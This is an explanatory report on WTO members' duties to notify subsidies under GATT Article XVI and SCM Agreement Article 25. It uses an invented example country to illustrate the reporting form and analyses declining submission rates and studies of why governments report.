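# WTO members' compliance with subsidy notification duties

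## What members must report and who reads it

The World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the common rules of world trade, requires each member government to tell the others which subsidies it gives to its own producers, in a written report called a notification. This duty comes from Article XVI:1 of the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and Article 25 of the Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures (the SCM Agreement), which took effect with the WTO in 1995. According to Bahamas Trade Info's *Transparency remains core priority in work of subsidies committee* (2025), Jungsoo Hur, chair of the committee that reviews the notifications, described them as the most fundamental transparency obligation under the SCM Agreement and voiced concern about chronically low submission rates.

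Governments want this information because a subsidy is hard to see from abroad. Tariffs are listed in published schedules and collected at the border, but a subsidy may be a line in a provincial budget, a tax credit or a cheap loan from a state bank. If a subsidy lets a firm undercut its foreign rivals, other members may respond with a countervailing duty (an extra import charge that offsets the subsidy) or a formal dispute, but only if they know the subsidy exists.

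### The duty in the 1947 agreement

Under Article XVI:1 of the 1947 GATT, a government that grants or maintains a subsidy which operates "directly or indirectly" to increase exports or reduce imports must notify the other parties in writing. It must give the extent and nature of the subsidy, its estimated effect on the quantities traded, and the circumstances that make it necessary. If the subsidy causes or threatens serious prejudice to another country's interests, the 1947 text requires the granting government only to discuss, on request, the possibility of limiting it.

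The WTO's *Article XVI Subsidies*, a chapter of its index of GATT practice, traces how governments interpreted the article. The drafters replaced "anticipated effect" with "estimated effect" to avoid suggesting that anyone could accurately predict a subsidy's effect. In 1960, a panel took this effect to mean the difference from what exports and imports would have been without the subsidy. In its 1961 report, the panel declined to define "subsidy" because it thought any definition would cover measures nobody had meant to include.

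The GATT parties arranged for subsidy reporting in 1950, adopted a questionnaire in 1960 and settled in 1962 on a full report every third year, with reports of changes in between. GATT's *Subsidies* (1990), a notice to governments, follows the same schedule, with full answers due in January 1990 and only changes due in 1991 and 1992.

Complaints about missing reports are nearly as old as the questionnaire. The 1961 panel found that some governments' failure to report had "partly frustrated" the article. It attributed this failure partly to fear of exposure, which it thought was mistaken because other governments could demand consultations about a subsidy whether or not it had been reported. But in December 1984, a GATT committee noted that all but one of the signatories of the subsidies code then in force had submitted their full reports. That code bound only the governments that had chosen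 to sign it, so its record is little evidence of how well governments would comply with a duty that bound every member.

### What counts as a subsidy

Article 1 of the WTO's *Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures* defines a subsidy, which the GATT had not done. A subsidy exists when a government or public body makes a financial contribution that confers a benefit.

"Financial contribution" covers grants, loans and share purchases, as well as loan guarantees, even if no money changes hands. It also covers taxes that the state would normally collect but does not, goods and services that the state provides, other than general infrastructure, and goods that it buys. A payment still counts if the government instructs a private bank to make it. Income or price support can also meet the definition of a subsidy, in place of a financial contribution.

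The programme of the WTO's November workshop for officials who prepare notifications presents benefit as a comparison with the market (WTO, 2026). A state loan at half the rate a commercial bank would charge is a subsidy, but a state loan at the full commercial rate is only a financial contribution, because it leaves the borrower no better off than a bank loan would.

The duty in Article 25 covers only subsidies that are specific, as defined in Article 2. A subsidy is specific if the law limits it to certain firms or industries, or to firms in a designated region. It is not specific if eligibility follows automatically from neutral criteria, such as the number of employees, and officials stick to those criteria. Setting a generally applicable tax rate never counts as a specific subsidy. A scheme formally open to everyone may still be specific if a few firms are its main users, if some firms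 receive disproportionately large sums, or if officials use their discretion to favour certain firms. The Agreement prohibits subsidies that depend on exporting or on using domestic instead of imported goods, and always treats them as specific.

Officials can disagree in good faith about how these tests apply. To decide whether a research tax credit is specific in practice, for example, an official needs data on who claimed it and how much they claimed, and the tax authority may not have sorted its records that way.

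Members must mainly report specific subsidies, which Article 25 covers. Under the rules that members adopted for the reporting form, Article XVI:1 also requires them to report non-specific subsidies that raise exports or reduce imports. The WTO's *Technical Cooperation Handbook on Notification Requirements* (1996) reproduces these rules and lists examples from members' reports, including cash payments to computer makers, below-market loans to fishermen for boats, and provincial land sold cheaply to priority industries. In a chapter of Baroncini (2025), *The WTO as Major Driver of Sustainable Development and its Reform Process*, trade lawyer Luca Rubini describes the duty as covering specific subsidies only, which is right for Article 25 but not quite for the duty as a whole.

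### Article 25, paragraph by paragraph

Members must submit their notifications by 30 June of each year (Article 25.1). They must report every specific subsidy granted or maintained within their territory (Article 25.2). Because the duty covers the whole territory, a national government must also report subsidies from its provinces and cities, although Rubini points out that central governments sometimes do not know what the lower levels pay.

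Article 25.3 requires a report to be specific enough for other members to evaluate the trade effects and understand how the programme works. It must at least give the subsidy's form, amount (per unit if possible, otherwise in total), purpose and duration, along with statistics that let others assess its effect on trade. A government that leaves one of these out must explain why in the report itself (25.4). It should list subsidies for particular products or sectors by product or sector (25.5).

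A member that considers it has nothing to report must inform the Secretariat, the WTO's staff, in writing (25.6). This nil notification can be a single sentence. The 1996 handbook contains a model letter for a government with no subsidies and another for a government whose subsidies are neither specific nor trade-affecting. The two letters are worded identically, so another government reading one cannot tell which case applies.

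Under Article 25.7, notifying a measure does not prejudge its legal status, its effects or its nature, so a government that reports a grant does not admit that the grant breaks a rule, or even that it is a subsidy. Rubini takes the idea to be that governments can report without fear of a formal challenge. But the article does not stop another member from reading the report, drawing its own conclusions and opening a dispute, so governments still fear incriminating themselves.

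Any member may at any time ask another in writing about any subsidy, reported or not, or ask why the other government considers a measure exempt from reporting (25.8). The other government must answer "as quickly as possible and in a comprehensive manner" (25.9), but has no fixed deadline in days. The answer must contain enough detail for the questioner to "assess their compliance with the terms of this Agreement", a phrase that Rubini contrasts with the assurance in 25.7. A member that gets no proper answer may take the matter to the Committee on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures (the SCM Committee), on which every member sits.

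Article 25.10 allows counter-notification, in which one member reports a subsidy that another has not reported. A member that believes it has found such a subsidy first raises it with the government concerned. If that government does not then notify it promptly, the member may bring the alleged subsidy to the Committee's attention itself, though members have seldom done so. The article's remaining two paragraphs cover countervailing duties and the authorities that impose them, not subsidy reports.

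Under Article 8.3, governments could once protect certain research, regional or environmental programmes from most challenges by notifying them in advance, which gave them what the handbook calls "insured non-actionable status". Article 31 set a five-year trial period for this arrangement, and members let it lapse.

### How three years became two

The formal timetable is the same as under the old GATT. Article 25.1 sets an annual deadline for notifications. Under Article 26.1, the Committee examines "new and full" notifications at special sessions every third year and examines updates at its regular meetings in between. Members submitted the first full reports under the new Agreement in 1995.

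Members have not rewritten either article, but they agreed in the Committee to concentrate on a full report every second year and give less weight to the annual updates. The WTO's *Convening Notice* (2024), the agenda for a special meeting that October, lists full reports for 2023 for review. A three-year cycle starting in 1995 would have skipped that year. World Trade Scanner's *WTO Flags Poor Subsidy Reporting Compliance, Urges Transparency* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the chair gave the number of members with reports outstanding for 2021, 2023 and 2025, which are also two years apart. In practice, members must therefore submit a full report every two years, by 30 June of each odd-numbered year.

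### The form, filled in

Members report on a standard form (document G/SCM/6/Rev.1). Mong and Xiang's *Methodological Paper for the WTO New and Full Subsidy Notifications Database* reproduces the form's ten items. Item 8 is a rule about layout, although people speak of ten questions.

The table below applies the form to an invented country, Arvenia, which pays grants to shipyards on its northern coast and whose report is due on 30 June 2025. The programme is a subsidy because a grant is a direct transfer of money on terms no commercial lender would offer. It is specific on two grounds, because it is limited to one industry and to one region.

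| Item | What it covers | Arvenia's entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Title or brief description | Northern Coast Shipyard Grant |
| 2 | Period covered, normally the last completed calendar or fiscal year | 1 January to 31 December 2024 |
| 3 | Policy objective or purpose | To modernise yards and keep jobs in a region of high unemployment |
| 4 | Background and legal authority | Regional Shipbuilding Act 2019, which the Ministry of Industry administers |
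| 5 | Form of the subsidy | Grant |
| 6 | To whom and how the government provides it | To shipbuilders with a yard in the Northern Coast province; the ministry pays 20% of the cost of approved equipment, on application |
| 7 | Subsidy per unit, or else the total or annual budget, with an explanation if there is no unit figure | No figure per ship, because the grant pays for equipment. Total: 60 million crowns in 2024, 55 million in 2023 |
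| 8 | Layout rule: one heading may cover several of items 3 to 7 if the report states which | Items 3 and 4 appear under one heading, marked as such |
| 9 | Duration and starting date | 1 January 2020 to 31 December 2029 |
| 10 | Statistics for assessing trade effects: the three latest years available, and an earlier representative year | Ships, in thousand gross tonnes. Production: 180 in 2019, then 210, 225 and 240 in 2022–2024. Exports: 110, then 150, 160 and 175. Imports: 50, then 40, 38 and 35. Consumption: 120, then 100, 103 and 100 |

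A trade official in a rival shipbuilding country can divide 60 million crowns by 240,000 tonnes to get 250 crowns of support per tonne. She can also see that exports have risen by more than half since the year before the programme began, and that imports have fallen. She cannot tell how much of that the grant caused and how much came from a good market for ships, which is the counterfactual question the GATT panel posed in 1960. She also cannot learn which yards received the money, since item 6 covers kinds of recipient and not their names. Arvenia chose the statistics itself, because item 10 lets the reporting government judge their nature and scope.

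Mong and Xiang, who work at the WTO, converted the 2021 reports into a spreadsheet and found that members reword the form's questions, skip them or run them together. Norway leaves out item 1 and usually starts with the authority responsible. Poland merged items 2 and 9. China put whole programmes into single rows of a table. Mong and Xiang had to match the questions in the reports to the form by hand, which was the most laborious part of the work. They also warn against counting each row as a separate programme, because one programme may appear twice in a report under slightly different names. The same problem affects any attempt to measure completeness by counting entries.

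A deeper weakness of the form is that readers cannot tell whether a member that reports nothing about steel has no steel subsidies or has neglected to list them. *A New Template for Notifying Subsidies to the WTO* (Steenblik and Simón, 2010) proposes requiring governments to declare the absence of subsidies sector by sector, so that omitting a subsidy would mean making a false statement. Members' agreed format is still G/SCM/6/Rev.1, as the WTO's workshop programme confirms. A separate agreement now requires extra information about fishing subsidies.

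### From the ministry to Geneva

The process starts each year when Secretariat staff email the head of each member's delegation a list of the regular notifications that member owes, according to WTO training slides from 2026. The staff then email reminders of those still outstanding.

Officials in the capital have to identify which programmes are notifiable, collect the information, draft the entries and get them approved. In Arvenia, someone in the trade ministry would write to the industry ministry about the shipyard grant, to the tax authority about credits and exemptions, and to each province about any subsidies of its own. Any of these offices can delay the whole report, and some may object to an entry.

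After approving the report, the government submits it to the Central Registry of Notifications in Geneva. The registry passes it to the division concerned, and staff then translate it, prepare it for distribution and publish it in the WTO's online archive.

Some of the other members then read the report and send written questions. The reporting government replies in writing, and the Committee takes up the report at a meeting. The October 2024 agenda, for example, lists numbered documents with questions from Japan and from the United Kingdom under Australia's 2023 report. Members can also use these meetings to ask why a programme is missing from a report or why a government has not sent one.

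Under Article 26 the Committee "shall examine" notifications, but it does not grade them, and the article contains no procedure for declaring one inadequate. The Committee could look further by asking the Permanent Group of Experts, five independent specialists provided for in Article 24, for an advisory opinion on whether a measure is a subsidy. Under Article 24.5 it may also seek information from any source it thinks appropriate, provided it first informs the member in whose territory the source lies. Rubini believes that the Committee has never used this power. In practice governments remain the only source of information about their own subsidies, unless another government intervenes.

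### What the Secretariat may not do

The Secretariat sends the calls and reminders, publishes the reports, counts them, and trains officials who ask for help. It cannot look for subsidies itself. If its economists read in a newspaper that a member has begun to support its steel mills, they have no authority to open a file, demand an explanation or add the programme to that member's report. They also cannot rule that a report is false or inadequate.

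Rubini writes that the Secretariat "has its hands completely tied" and can neither identify nor assess a subsidy on its own initiative. He attributes this partly to the Agreement's silence but more to governments' belief that the WTO is "member-driven", so enforcement is up to them, not the organisation. The few analytical tasks the Agreement gives Secretariat staff are similarly limited. Under Article 27.6, for instance, they may calculate whether a developing country has reached a set share of world trade in a product, but only when a member asks, and the calculation uses trade figures, not subsidy data.

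### Late, missing and incomplete

Three different failures go by the name of non-compliance, and the evidence for each comes from a different place.

A report is late if it arrives after 30 June of the year in which it is due. Anyone can check this from the date of receipt, but it is no measure of the report's contents. Arvenia might send a flawless report two years late, and its shipyard grant would have kept paying out unreported in the meantime.

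A report is missing if the government has not submitted it by the day of the count. Some missing reports arrive later and are then classed as late, while others never arrive, so the number missing depends partly on the age of the cycle. *WTO Disappointed in Members Ignoring Requests to Report Their Subsidies* (Williams, 2016) reports that in October 2016, 89 members had yet to submit their 2015 report and 63 had yet to submit the one for 2013, more than three years after its deadline. Members had had two more years to submit the 2013 report, so the lower figure does not show that they were more diligent in that cycle.

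The usual measure of compliance is the submission rate, which the WTO calculates for notifications in general as the number submitted as a percentage of the number expected. The rate counts a nil notification the same as a five-hundred-page report. WTO committees differ on how to count the European Union and its member states, which affects the number expected.

A report is incomplete if it leaves out subsidies it should contain. Suppose Arvenia has 40 reportable programmes worth 2 billion crowns a year and reports 30 of them, worth 500 million. Its report is 75% complete by number of programmes but 25% complete by value. If Arvenia sends a nil notification instead, completeness falls to zero, but the submission rate stays the same. An entry can also lack required information, as when the shipyard grant is listed with no amount under item 7, and counting programmes doesn't reveal that gap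 either.

Completeness is the hardest of these to measure because it requires knowing the true total, 40 programmes and 2 billion crowns. Arvenia's government may know that total, but might not because its provinces keep their own accounts. The Secretariat has no mandate to find out. The WTO distinguishes submission from timeliness, quality and completeness in its training slides, and acknowledges that only members can assess part of this. An outsider who wants to know what a report leaves out has to list the country's subsidies from budgets, company accounts and the press, and then decide which were specific.

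## Official counts of reports submitted since 1995

The Secretariat counts subsidy reports in a compendium that it updates twice a year (document series G/SCM/W/546). The Committee's chair announces the main figures at Committee meetings. By 30 October 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, 73 members had submitted their 2025 report and 93 had not, according to the WTO's summary of that day's meeting. The chair, Raimondas Alisauskas of Lithuania, contrasted this 44% submission rate with 77% for the 1995 cycle.

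The contrast exaggerates the decline, because members have had three decades to send in their 1995 reports. Early reporting in the 2025 cycle was about as good as at the same stage of the 2015 cycle, but fewer members now catch up afterwards.

### The rate for each cycle

The WTO's trade monitoring report of late 2024 gives the rate for every cycle up to 2023, as of 2 October 2024. The last row of the table below is the chair's figure from October 2026, which the WTO's summary does not split into nil and other reports.

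| Cycle | Reported subsidies | Sent a nil notification | Submission rate | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 51% | 26% | 77% | 23% |
| 1998 | 40% | 17% | 57% | 43% |
| 2001 | 45% | 15% | 60% | 40% |
| 2003 | 45% | 14% | 59% | 41% |
| 2005 | 48% | 13% | 61% | 39% |
| 2007 | 49% | 12% | 61% | 39% |
| 2009 | 49% | 18% | 67% | 33% |
| 2011 | 48% | 22% | 70% | 30% |
| 2013 | 50% | 19% | 69% | 31% |
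| 2015 | 49% | 19% | 68% | 32% |
| 2017 | 48% | 16% | 64% | 36% |
| 2019 | 46% | 11% | 57% | 43% |
| 2021 | 41% | 9% | 50% | 50% |
| 2023 | 42% | 7% | 49% | 51% |
| 2025 | – | – | 44% | 56% |

The rate dropped twenty points between the 1995 and 1998 cycles, climbed back to 70% for 2011, and has been lower for each cycle since. Extra time to report cannot explain the first drop, because by 2024 members had had 29 years to send their 1995 reports and 26 years to send their 1998 ones. The 1995 rate was unusually high, so any comparison that starts there will show a large decline, whatever members have done in the past decade. The fall to 2025 is 33 points when measured from 1995 but 13 when measured from 1998. The WTO also had fewer members in 1995, so the two rates in the chair's comparison describe different groups of countries.

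Members submit a somewhat larger share of their farm reports than of their subsidy reports. On a simple average of the fourteen cycles up to 2023, 38% of subsidy reports were missing. In agriculture, where members owe up to five kinds of regular report, about 23% of the reports expected for 1995–2022 were missing in September 2024. But 1,852 of the 2,053 missing farm reports concerned domestic support or export subsidies, probably in part because more members owe those two reports than owe the ones on tariff quotas and special safeguards.

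### Comparing cycles at the same age

Members keep submitting late reports for years. In March 2019, the Secretariat said 48% of members had not reported for the 2017 cycle, according to Sharon Atieno of the news site Science Africa. By October 2024, that share had fallen to 36%. The 1995 figure also fell over the same period, from 25% to 23%, although a change in how staff count could explain that drop. The WTO's agenda for the special meeting of October 2024 lists a report from the Democratic Republic of the Congo that appears to cover cycles back to 2005.

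Descriptions of the trend often ignore that members have had less time to submit late notifications for recent cycles. *WTO members' notification obligations over time* (Valencia, 2024) describes a "clear uptick" in non-reporting since 1995, and the WTO's monitoring report describes the increase as remarkable. The last cycle in the monitoring report was only fifteen months past its deadline.

It is fairer to compare cycles the same number of months after their deadlines. The Committee's chairs have announced enough counts since 2016 to do this roughly. The next table shows these counts as shares of the membership, which was 164 from mid-2016 until August 2024 and has been 166 since. Each column covers cycles at a similar number of months after their deadlines.

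| Share of members missing, by time since the deadline | 10 months | 15–16 months | 22 months | 34–40 months | 46 months | 52–63 months | 70 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 cycle | – | – | – | 38% | – | – | 34% |
| 2015 cycle | – | 54% | – | – | 38% | 37% | 35% |
| 2017 cycle | – | – | 47% | – | 41% | – | – |
| 2019 cycle | – | over 50% | 49% | – | – | 43% | – |
| 2021 cycle | – | – | – | 50% | – | 48% | – |
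| 2023 cycle | 55% | 51% | – | 47% | – | – | – |
| 2025 cycle | 60% | 56% | – | – | – | – | – |

Most of the older counts come from press reports of what the chairs said. Williams reports the counts for October 2016. Atieno reports those for April 2019, when 77 members had not submitted notifications for 2017, 62 had not for 2015 and 55 had not for 2013. For October 2020, *As WTO Talks Continue on Subsidy Reform Initiatives, Concerns Persist*, from the environmental research institute IISD, reports only that more than half of the members had not submitted notifications for 2019.

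AllAg News' *Half of WTO Members Haven’t Filed Subsidy Reports* gives a later count of members that had not reported: 80 for 2019, 67 for 2017 and 57 for 2015. The article is undated but almost certainly from April 2021, after the October 2020 meeting and before the next reports fell due. It also gives an outdated WTO membership figure of 159. WTTL's *Turmoil at WTO over Subsidy Notifications and Environmental Policy Investigations* reports that 90 members' 2023 reports were still missing in spring 2024, and Third World Network gives "around 90". World Trade Scanner's account of the April 2026 meeting lists 100 members with missing reports for 2025, 78 for 2023 and 80 for 2021.

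These second-hand figures fit the WTO's own series. For example, the number missing for 2015 falls from 89 to 62, then to 60 and 57, and the WTO's figure of 32% for October 2024 is equivalent to about 52.

Sixteen months after the deadline, 89 of 164 members (54%) had not submitted their 2015 subsidy notifications, and 93 of 166 (56%) had not submitted their 2025 notifications. The 2025 figure is only three higher than the 2015 rate would give for today's membership. The 2023 cycle, at fifteen months, was slightly better than either. The early submission rate has therefore hardly changed in ten years. The rate for 2025 is five percentage points below the rate for 2023 at both times after the deadline for which there are counts, but one pair of cycles is too little to show a new trend.

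The gap between earlier and more recent reports appears years after the deadline. About forty months after each deadline, 63 members (38%) had not submitted their 2013 report, and half had not submitted their 2021 report. In autumn 2019, more than four years after the 2015 deadline, 60 members had still not submitted their 2015 report. In April 2026, 80 had not submitted their 2021 report, although they had had several months longer.

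The change is mainly that fewer members catch up on missing reports. Between October 2016 and April 2019, 27 members submitted a missing 2015 report. At that average pace, about sixteen 2023 reports would have arrived between October 2024 and April 2026. Only about six did, as the number missing fell from about 84 to 78. For the 2025 cycle to match the 2015 cycle, some 30 more members would have to report by April 2029.

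This decline is real but recent. The 2013 and 2015 cycles look almost the same after 70 months, and the 2017 cycle is slightly worse than the 2015 cycle after 46 months. The large gap appears with the 2021 reports. The pandemic may have delayed those reports, which fell due in its second year, but the 2023 cycle is only slightly better.

### Nil reports, EU states and world trade

Nil notifications account for 15 of the 21 percentage points by which the share of members notifying fell between the 2011 and 2023 cycles. The share sending a nil notification fell from 22% to 7%, while the share reporting subsidies fell from 48% to 42%. If the governments that stopped sending nil notifications had no subsidies, other members lost little information, but nobody can check that from the count. Some of the missing nil notifications may still arrive.

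The share of members that report actual subsidies has been steadier. It stayed between 45% and 50% for every cycle from 2001 to 2019, then fell to 41% for 2021 and 42% for 2023. Those are the lowest figures since 1998, though both cycles are recent and their shares will probably rise by a few percentage points.

The rate also depends heavily on how the Secretariat counts the European Union. The October 2026 counts of 73 and 93 add up to 166, the whole membership, so the EU and its 27 states count as 28 members. In May 2023, Mong and Xiang's database, which excludes nil notifications, had 2021 reports from 64 members, including all 28. Those 64 were 39% of the 164 members at the time. If the EU were counted once, the figure would be 37 out of 137, or 27%.

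If the EU and its 27 member states are all among the 73 members that submitted reports for the 2025 cycle, counting the EU once would lower the submission rate from 44% to 33% (46 out of 139). The WTO does this for anti-dumping reports, where the figures in the same monitoring report add up to 137 because the EU is a single member. Counting the states separately makes sense for subsidies, since each state runs its own programmes and has its own report. But it means that one well-organised bloc supplies a large part of the total, and the rate for other members is much lower than the published rate.

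The Secretariat's published rates give every member the same weight, however much it trades or spends. Seychelles, which is on Mong and Xiang's list of members that reported subsidies for 2021, counts for as much as China. Only a minority of members reported, but they include China, the EU, the United States, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Canada and Mexico, which together account for well over half of world trade. An exact figure for the reporting members' share would require weighting each member by its trade.

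### Large economies that report late

India, Russia, Indonesia and South Africa were not on Mong and Xiang's list on 23 May 2023, almost 23 months after the 2021 deadline. The list leaves out nil notifications, so their absence shows only that none of the four had reported any subsidies for that cycle by then.

In October 2026 the Committee took up outstanding reports from earlier cycles, notably from India and Peru. It was also still reviewing India's 2023 report, 40 months after it was due.

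A late review, however, does not prove that a report was submitted late. The Committee was still reviewing Russia's 2019 report in October 2026, more than seven years after it fell due. But AllAg News mentions the same report as already under continued review in 2021, so Russia must have submitted it by then. Russia's absence from the 2021 list is better evidence of a late or missing report.

The same caution applies to the 2025 reports that the Committee examined in October 2026. These came from 17 countries, including Japan, Mexico, Thailand, the Philippines, Chile and four EU states (Croatia, Luxembourg, Portugal and Romania). The number of members that had not reported for 2025 had fallen by only seven since April, from 100 to 93, so at least ten of the 17 must have sent something before the April count. Japan is also among the members whose 2025 reports the Committee was continuing to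 review, perhaps because it submitted its report in parts. The United States is in neither group, so it may not have reported yet, or the Committee may have finished reviewing its report.

*Notification and Transparency Issues in the WTO* (2019), a paper from the South Centre, a policy institute of developing countries, points out that no member, including the United States, the EU and Japan, fully meets all its WTO notification duties. Those three were then sponsoring stricter rules on reporting. The statement covers every WTO agreement, so it does not show that they were late with their subsidy reports.

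### The Goods Council's decision of November 2026

In November 2026 the Council for Trade in Goods, which oversees the WTO's committees on trade in goods, asked the Secretariat for a yearly analysis of notifications. According to the WTO's *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns* (2026), the analysis will combine information on 18 WTO bodies and 92 reporting requirements. It will cover the flow of notifications, submission rates and timeliness.

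The WTO's agenda for an earlier Council meeting lists a Secretariat report on the status of regular and one-time notifications from 1995 to 2025. The WTO's training slides from 2026 give submission rates across the goods agreements as of 31 December 2024. For least-developed countries, the rate was 39.9% for regular and periodic notifications, which include subsidy notifications, and 60.2% for one-time notifications.

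Timeliness is harder to measure. According to the slides, measuring some aspects of compliance requires data that the WTO does not yet hold in database format. Even for submission rates, the staff had to reconstruct part of the record from published notifications. If the new analysis gives the number of subsidy reports received by the deadline and at fixed intervals afterwards, outsiders can compare cycles without piecing together chairs' remarks from the press.

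The Council also asked for changes to the Notifications Portal, the WTO's website for these records, and will discuss further improvements in 2027.

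## Statistical studies of which members report

The Secretariat's counts show how many members report, but not why some fail to. A government may lack the staff to prepare a report, or it may see no reason to tell its rivals what it spends. The remedy depends on the reason, since training helps only a government that wants to report. Researchers can test for these reasons by comparing strong administrations with weak ones, or duties that offer governments different rewards.

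### Thirty-nine duties over twenty years

*Supply of Policy Information in the World Trade Organization* (Karlas and Parízek 2019, in print 2020) is the first systematic comparison of members' compliance with notification duties. It covers 39 duties in goods trade, out of about 170 in the whole WTO system, from 1995 to 2014. Karlas and Parízek scored each member on each of its duties in each year, giving 22,121 scores of 0, 0.5 or 1, where 1 means full compliance.

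The mean score was 0.52. Members scored lower on regular duties, which recur every year or every few years (0.37), than on one-time duties, such as submitting a law (0.59). One-time duties must carry about two thirds of the weight for these two figures to average 0.52, so the overall mean is a poor guide to compliance with regular duties such as subsidy notification.

A one-time duty is easier to fulfil than a recurring one because a government can still meet it by sending its law ten years late, while each missed regular report adds a new gap. According to the WTO's trade monitoring report of November 2025, 128 of 139 members had sent in their laws on safeguards (temporary restrictions on surging imports) or stated that they had none by September 2025. Only 43 members had sent the 2024 report on state trading enterprises, which is due every two years.

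Some governments complied with well over 80% of their duties and others with less than 20%. Tariff reports show a similar split. According to the same WTO report, in October 2025 the WTO's database had no years missing for 49 of 138 tariff schedules, one to five years missing for 39, and at least six years missing for 50. Members that report badly tend to have a long backlog rather than an occasional late year.

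### Size, memberships and administrative capacity

Karlas and Parízek tested five explanations for these differences, based on governments' trade policy preferences and on their institutions, and found support for four. They emphasised administrative capacity and membership of international organisations most. They also found that larger economies comply much better.

The studies express the strength of each link as a standardised effect, measured in standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely values are spread). This makes the effects comparable even though the factors come in different units (dollars of output, number of memberships, points on an index of government quality). An effect of 0.45 means that when a factor is one standard deviation higher, compliance is on average 0.45 standard deviations higher, with the other factors in the model held constant.

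| Factor | Standardised effect | Difference in score if the standard deviation of compliance were 0.20 (invented figure) |
|---|---|---|
| Economic size | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Membership of international organisations | 0.23 | about 0.05 |
| Administrative capacity | just under 0.2 | just under 0.04 |

Capacity therefore matters, but the link with economic size, at 0.45, is more than twice as strong and could have several causes. A large economy can afford trade ministry staff to handle notifications, has more trading partners who read its reports and complain when one is missing, and has more to gain from a system in which others report too. The link with membership of international organisations is also ambiguous, because a government that joins many of them gets practice at writing reports but may also have been more cooperative to begin with.

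The results are correlations, so they show which kinds of country report more, but not whether funding extra officials would lead a country to report more. Like the submission rate, the scores do not reflect what a notification contains. This matters especially for large economies, which score well on filing and also have the most subsidies to leave out.

The study also covers goods notifications in general. Most of these notifications expose a government to much less risk than a subsidy report does, since few rivals will impose a countervailing duty because of a customs valuation law. An average over 39 notification duties could largely hide whatever makes governments reluctant to report subsidies in particular.

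### Why the study finds no decline

Karlas and Parízek found no trend in compliance over time, whereas the Committee's chair reports that the submission rate fell from 77% for 1995 to 44% for 2025. Karlas and Parízek also scored compliance with duties on subsidies and countervailing measures at 0.6 or more, well above the latest official rates.

Both differences arise mainly because their data end in 2014. By then the submission rate for subsidy reports had recovered from its early drop, and its steady fall began only with the 2015 cycle. The rates for the nine cycles from 1995 to 2013 average 65%, which agrees well with a score of 0.6 or more, and a straight line fitted to them rises by less than a fifth of a percentage point a year.

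Reporting on state trading enterprises has also declined. According to the WTO, between 62 and 72 members reported for each cycle from 1995 to 2016. The number then fell to 57 for 2018, 52 for 2020, 53 for 2022 and 43 for 2024. The 2024 figure will rise as late reports arrive, but the 2018 reports were already seven years past their deadline when the Secretariat counted them. Because this decline began at about the same time as the decline in subsidy reporting, a cause specific to subsidies is less likely to be the whole explanation.

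The category that Karlas and Parízek scored also includes the reports members must make twice a year on the countervailing duties they have imposed. Members file these more reliably than subsidy reports. For the second half of 2024, 59 of 139 members (counting the EU as one) sent such a report and another 48 had a one-time nil notification on record, for a combined 77%.

The one-time nil notification accounts for much of this. A member without an authority that can investigate foreign subsidies may say so once, and the statement stays valid until it sets one up. Without this option, the rate would have been 42%, unless some of those 48 members had sent a new report every six months. Subsidy reports have no such option, so a government with nothing to report must say so every two years, and fewer and fewer do. A standing nil notification would probably raise the submission rate with little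 burden on anyone, but it would also let a government that has since started paying subsidies avoid reporting them.

### Reporting after another country's dispute

Karlas and Parízek compare countries with one another. *Shining Light on Regulatory Policies* (Davis and Li 2023) follows the same countries over time, which gives better evidence of cause and effect. It examines whether governments report more after observing a WTO dispute at close range. The data are notifications under two agreements, one on food safety and animal and plant health, the other on technical standards such as labelling and product safety rules. Both agreements require governments to notify new rules that affect trade while the rules are still drafts, except in health emergencies.

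The data contain 78,683 notifications that 135 members submitted between 1995 and 2022, of which 47,540 concern technical standards and 31,143 concern food safety. The main analysis includes only notices of new rules and excludes corrections and follow-ups.

Davis and Li looked mainly at third parties, members that join a case to follow it and give their views but are neither the complainant nor the respondent. Notifications were rising almost everywhere, which would have made a simple before-and-after comparison misleading, so they used a difference-in-differences design. This subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group of interest. Suppose a country sends 10 notifications in the year before it first joins a dispute and 15 the year after, while similar countries that stay out go from 10 to 11. The estimated effect of joining is then an increase of about 36% (15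 divided by 11), rather than the full 50%.

The result depends on finding similar countries to compare. Davis and Li compared each new third party with members that had the same record of taking part in disputes over the previous five years. They gave more weight to members that resembled the third party in past notifications, income, trade, tariffs, voting at the United Nations, democracy, quality of government and years of WTO membership.

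In the year of the complaint and each of the next four years, countries that joined a dispute as a third party for the first time sent 52.6% to 77.3% more notifications than the comparison group. Counted separately by agreement, they sent 28.5% to 58.8% more on technical standards and 31.4% to 59.5% more on food safety. The two groups did not differ significantly in the five years before the third parties joined, which is some evidence that the third parties were not already starting to notify more than the comparison group.

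Davis and Li offer two explanations. Officials learn from a dispute what the rules require, and they see that other members enforce those rules. Their further results fit the first explanation better. When they counted every dispute a country joined, not just its first, the increase in the same year shrank to 14.6%, and extra years as a third party brought no further increase. If fear of enforcement were the main cause, one would expect each new case to renew it.

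Members that were themselves the target of a complaint did not report more. Complainants sent 33.5% more notices in the year they complained, but no more than usual afterwards. Davis and Li expected this, reasoning that respondents have already resisted the rules and complainants already know them.

One study examined a long dispute that Mexico opened in 2008 over the American "dolphin-safe" label for tuna. Members that depended heavily on tuna exports then sent 16.6% to 34.5% more notices on technical standards, the subject of the dispute, but no more on food safety. This difference supports the idea that they were responding to the case. But the increase is small in absolute terms for exporters such as Tonga, Samoa and Fiji, which belong to a group of island countries that average about one notice every two years. The list of tuna-dependent members also includes Afghanistan, Mali and the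 Central African Republic, which have no coast, so it may not reliably identify the members that were following the case.

The larger doubt arises because governments choose whether to become third parties. Davis and Li mention that China, after joining the WTO in 2001, took part in other countries' disputes to learn the system. A government that decides to take the WTO seriously may both join disputes and improve its notifications, without either causing the other. Matching on income and past behaviour reduces this problem but cannot account for such a change in government policy. The effects also vary widely between disputes and are negative for some. Davis and Li report 90% confidence intervals, a looser standard than the more common 95%.

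The study also excludes members that had never sent a notification under either agreement, to concentrate on countries with enough capacity to use the system. It therefore provides no evidence about the members that never report, which are a large part of the problem in subsidy reporting.

### A test of the capacity explanation

The WTO's monitoring report names limited capacity as an important reason for poor reporting in general. But weak administration alone is not enough to prevent reporting, because poor countries report often under some agreements. In 2025, members sent a record 5,206 notifications on technical standards, and 17 African members sent about 2,400 of them, or 46%.

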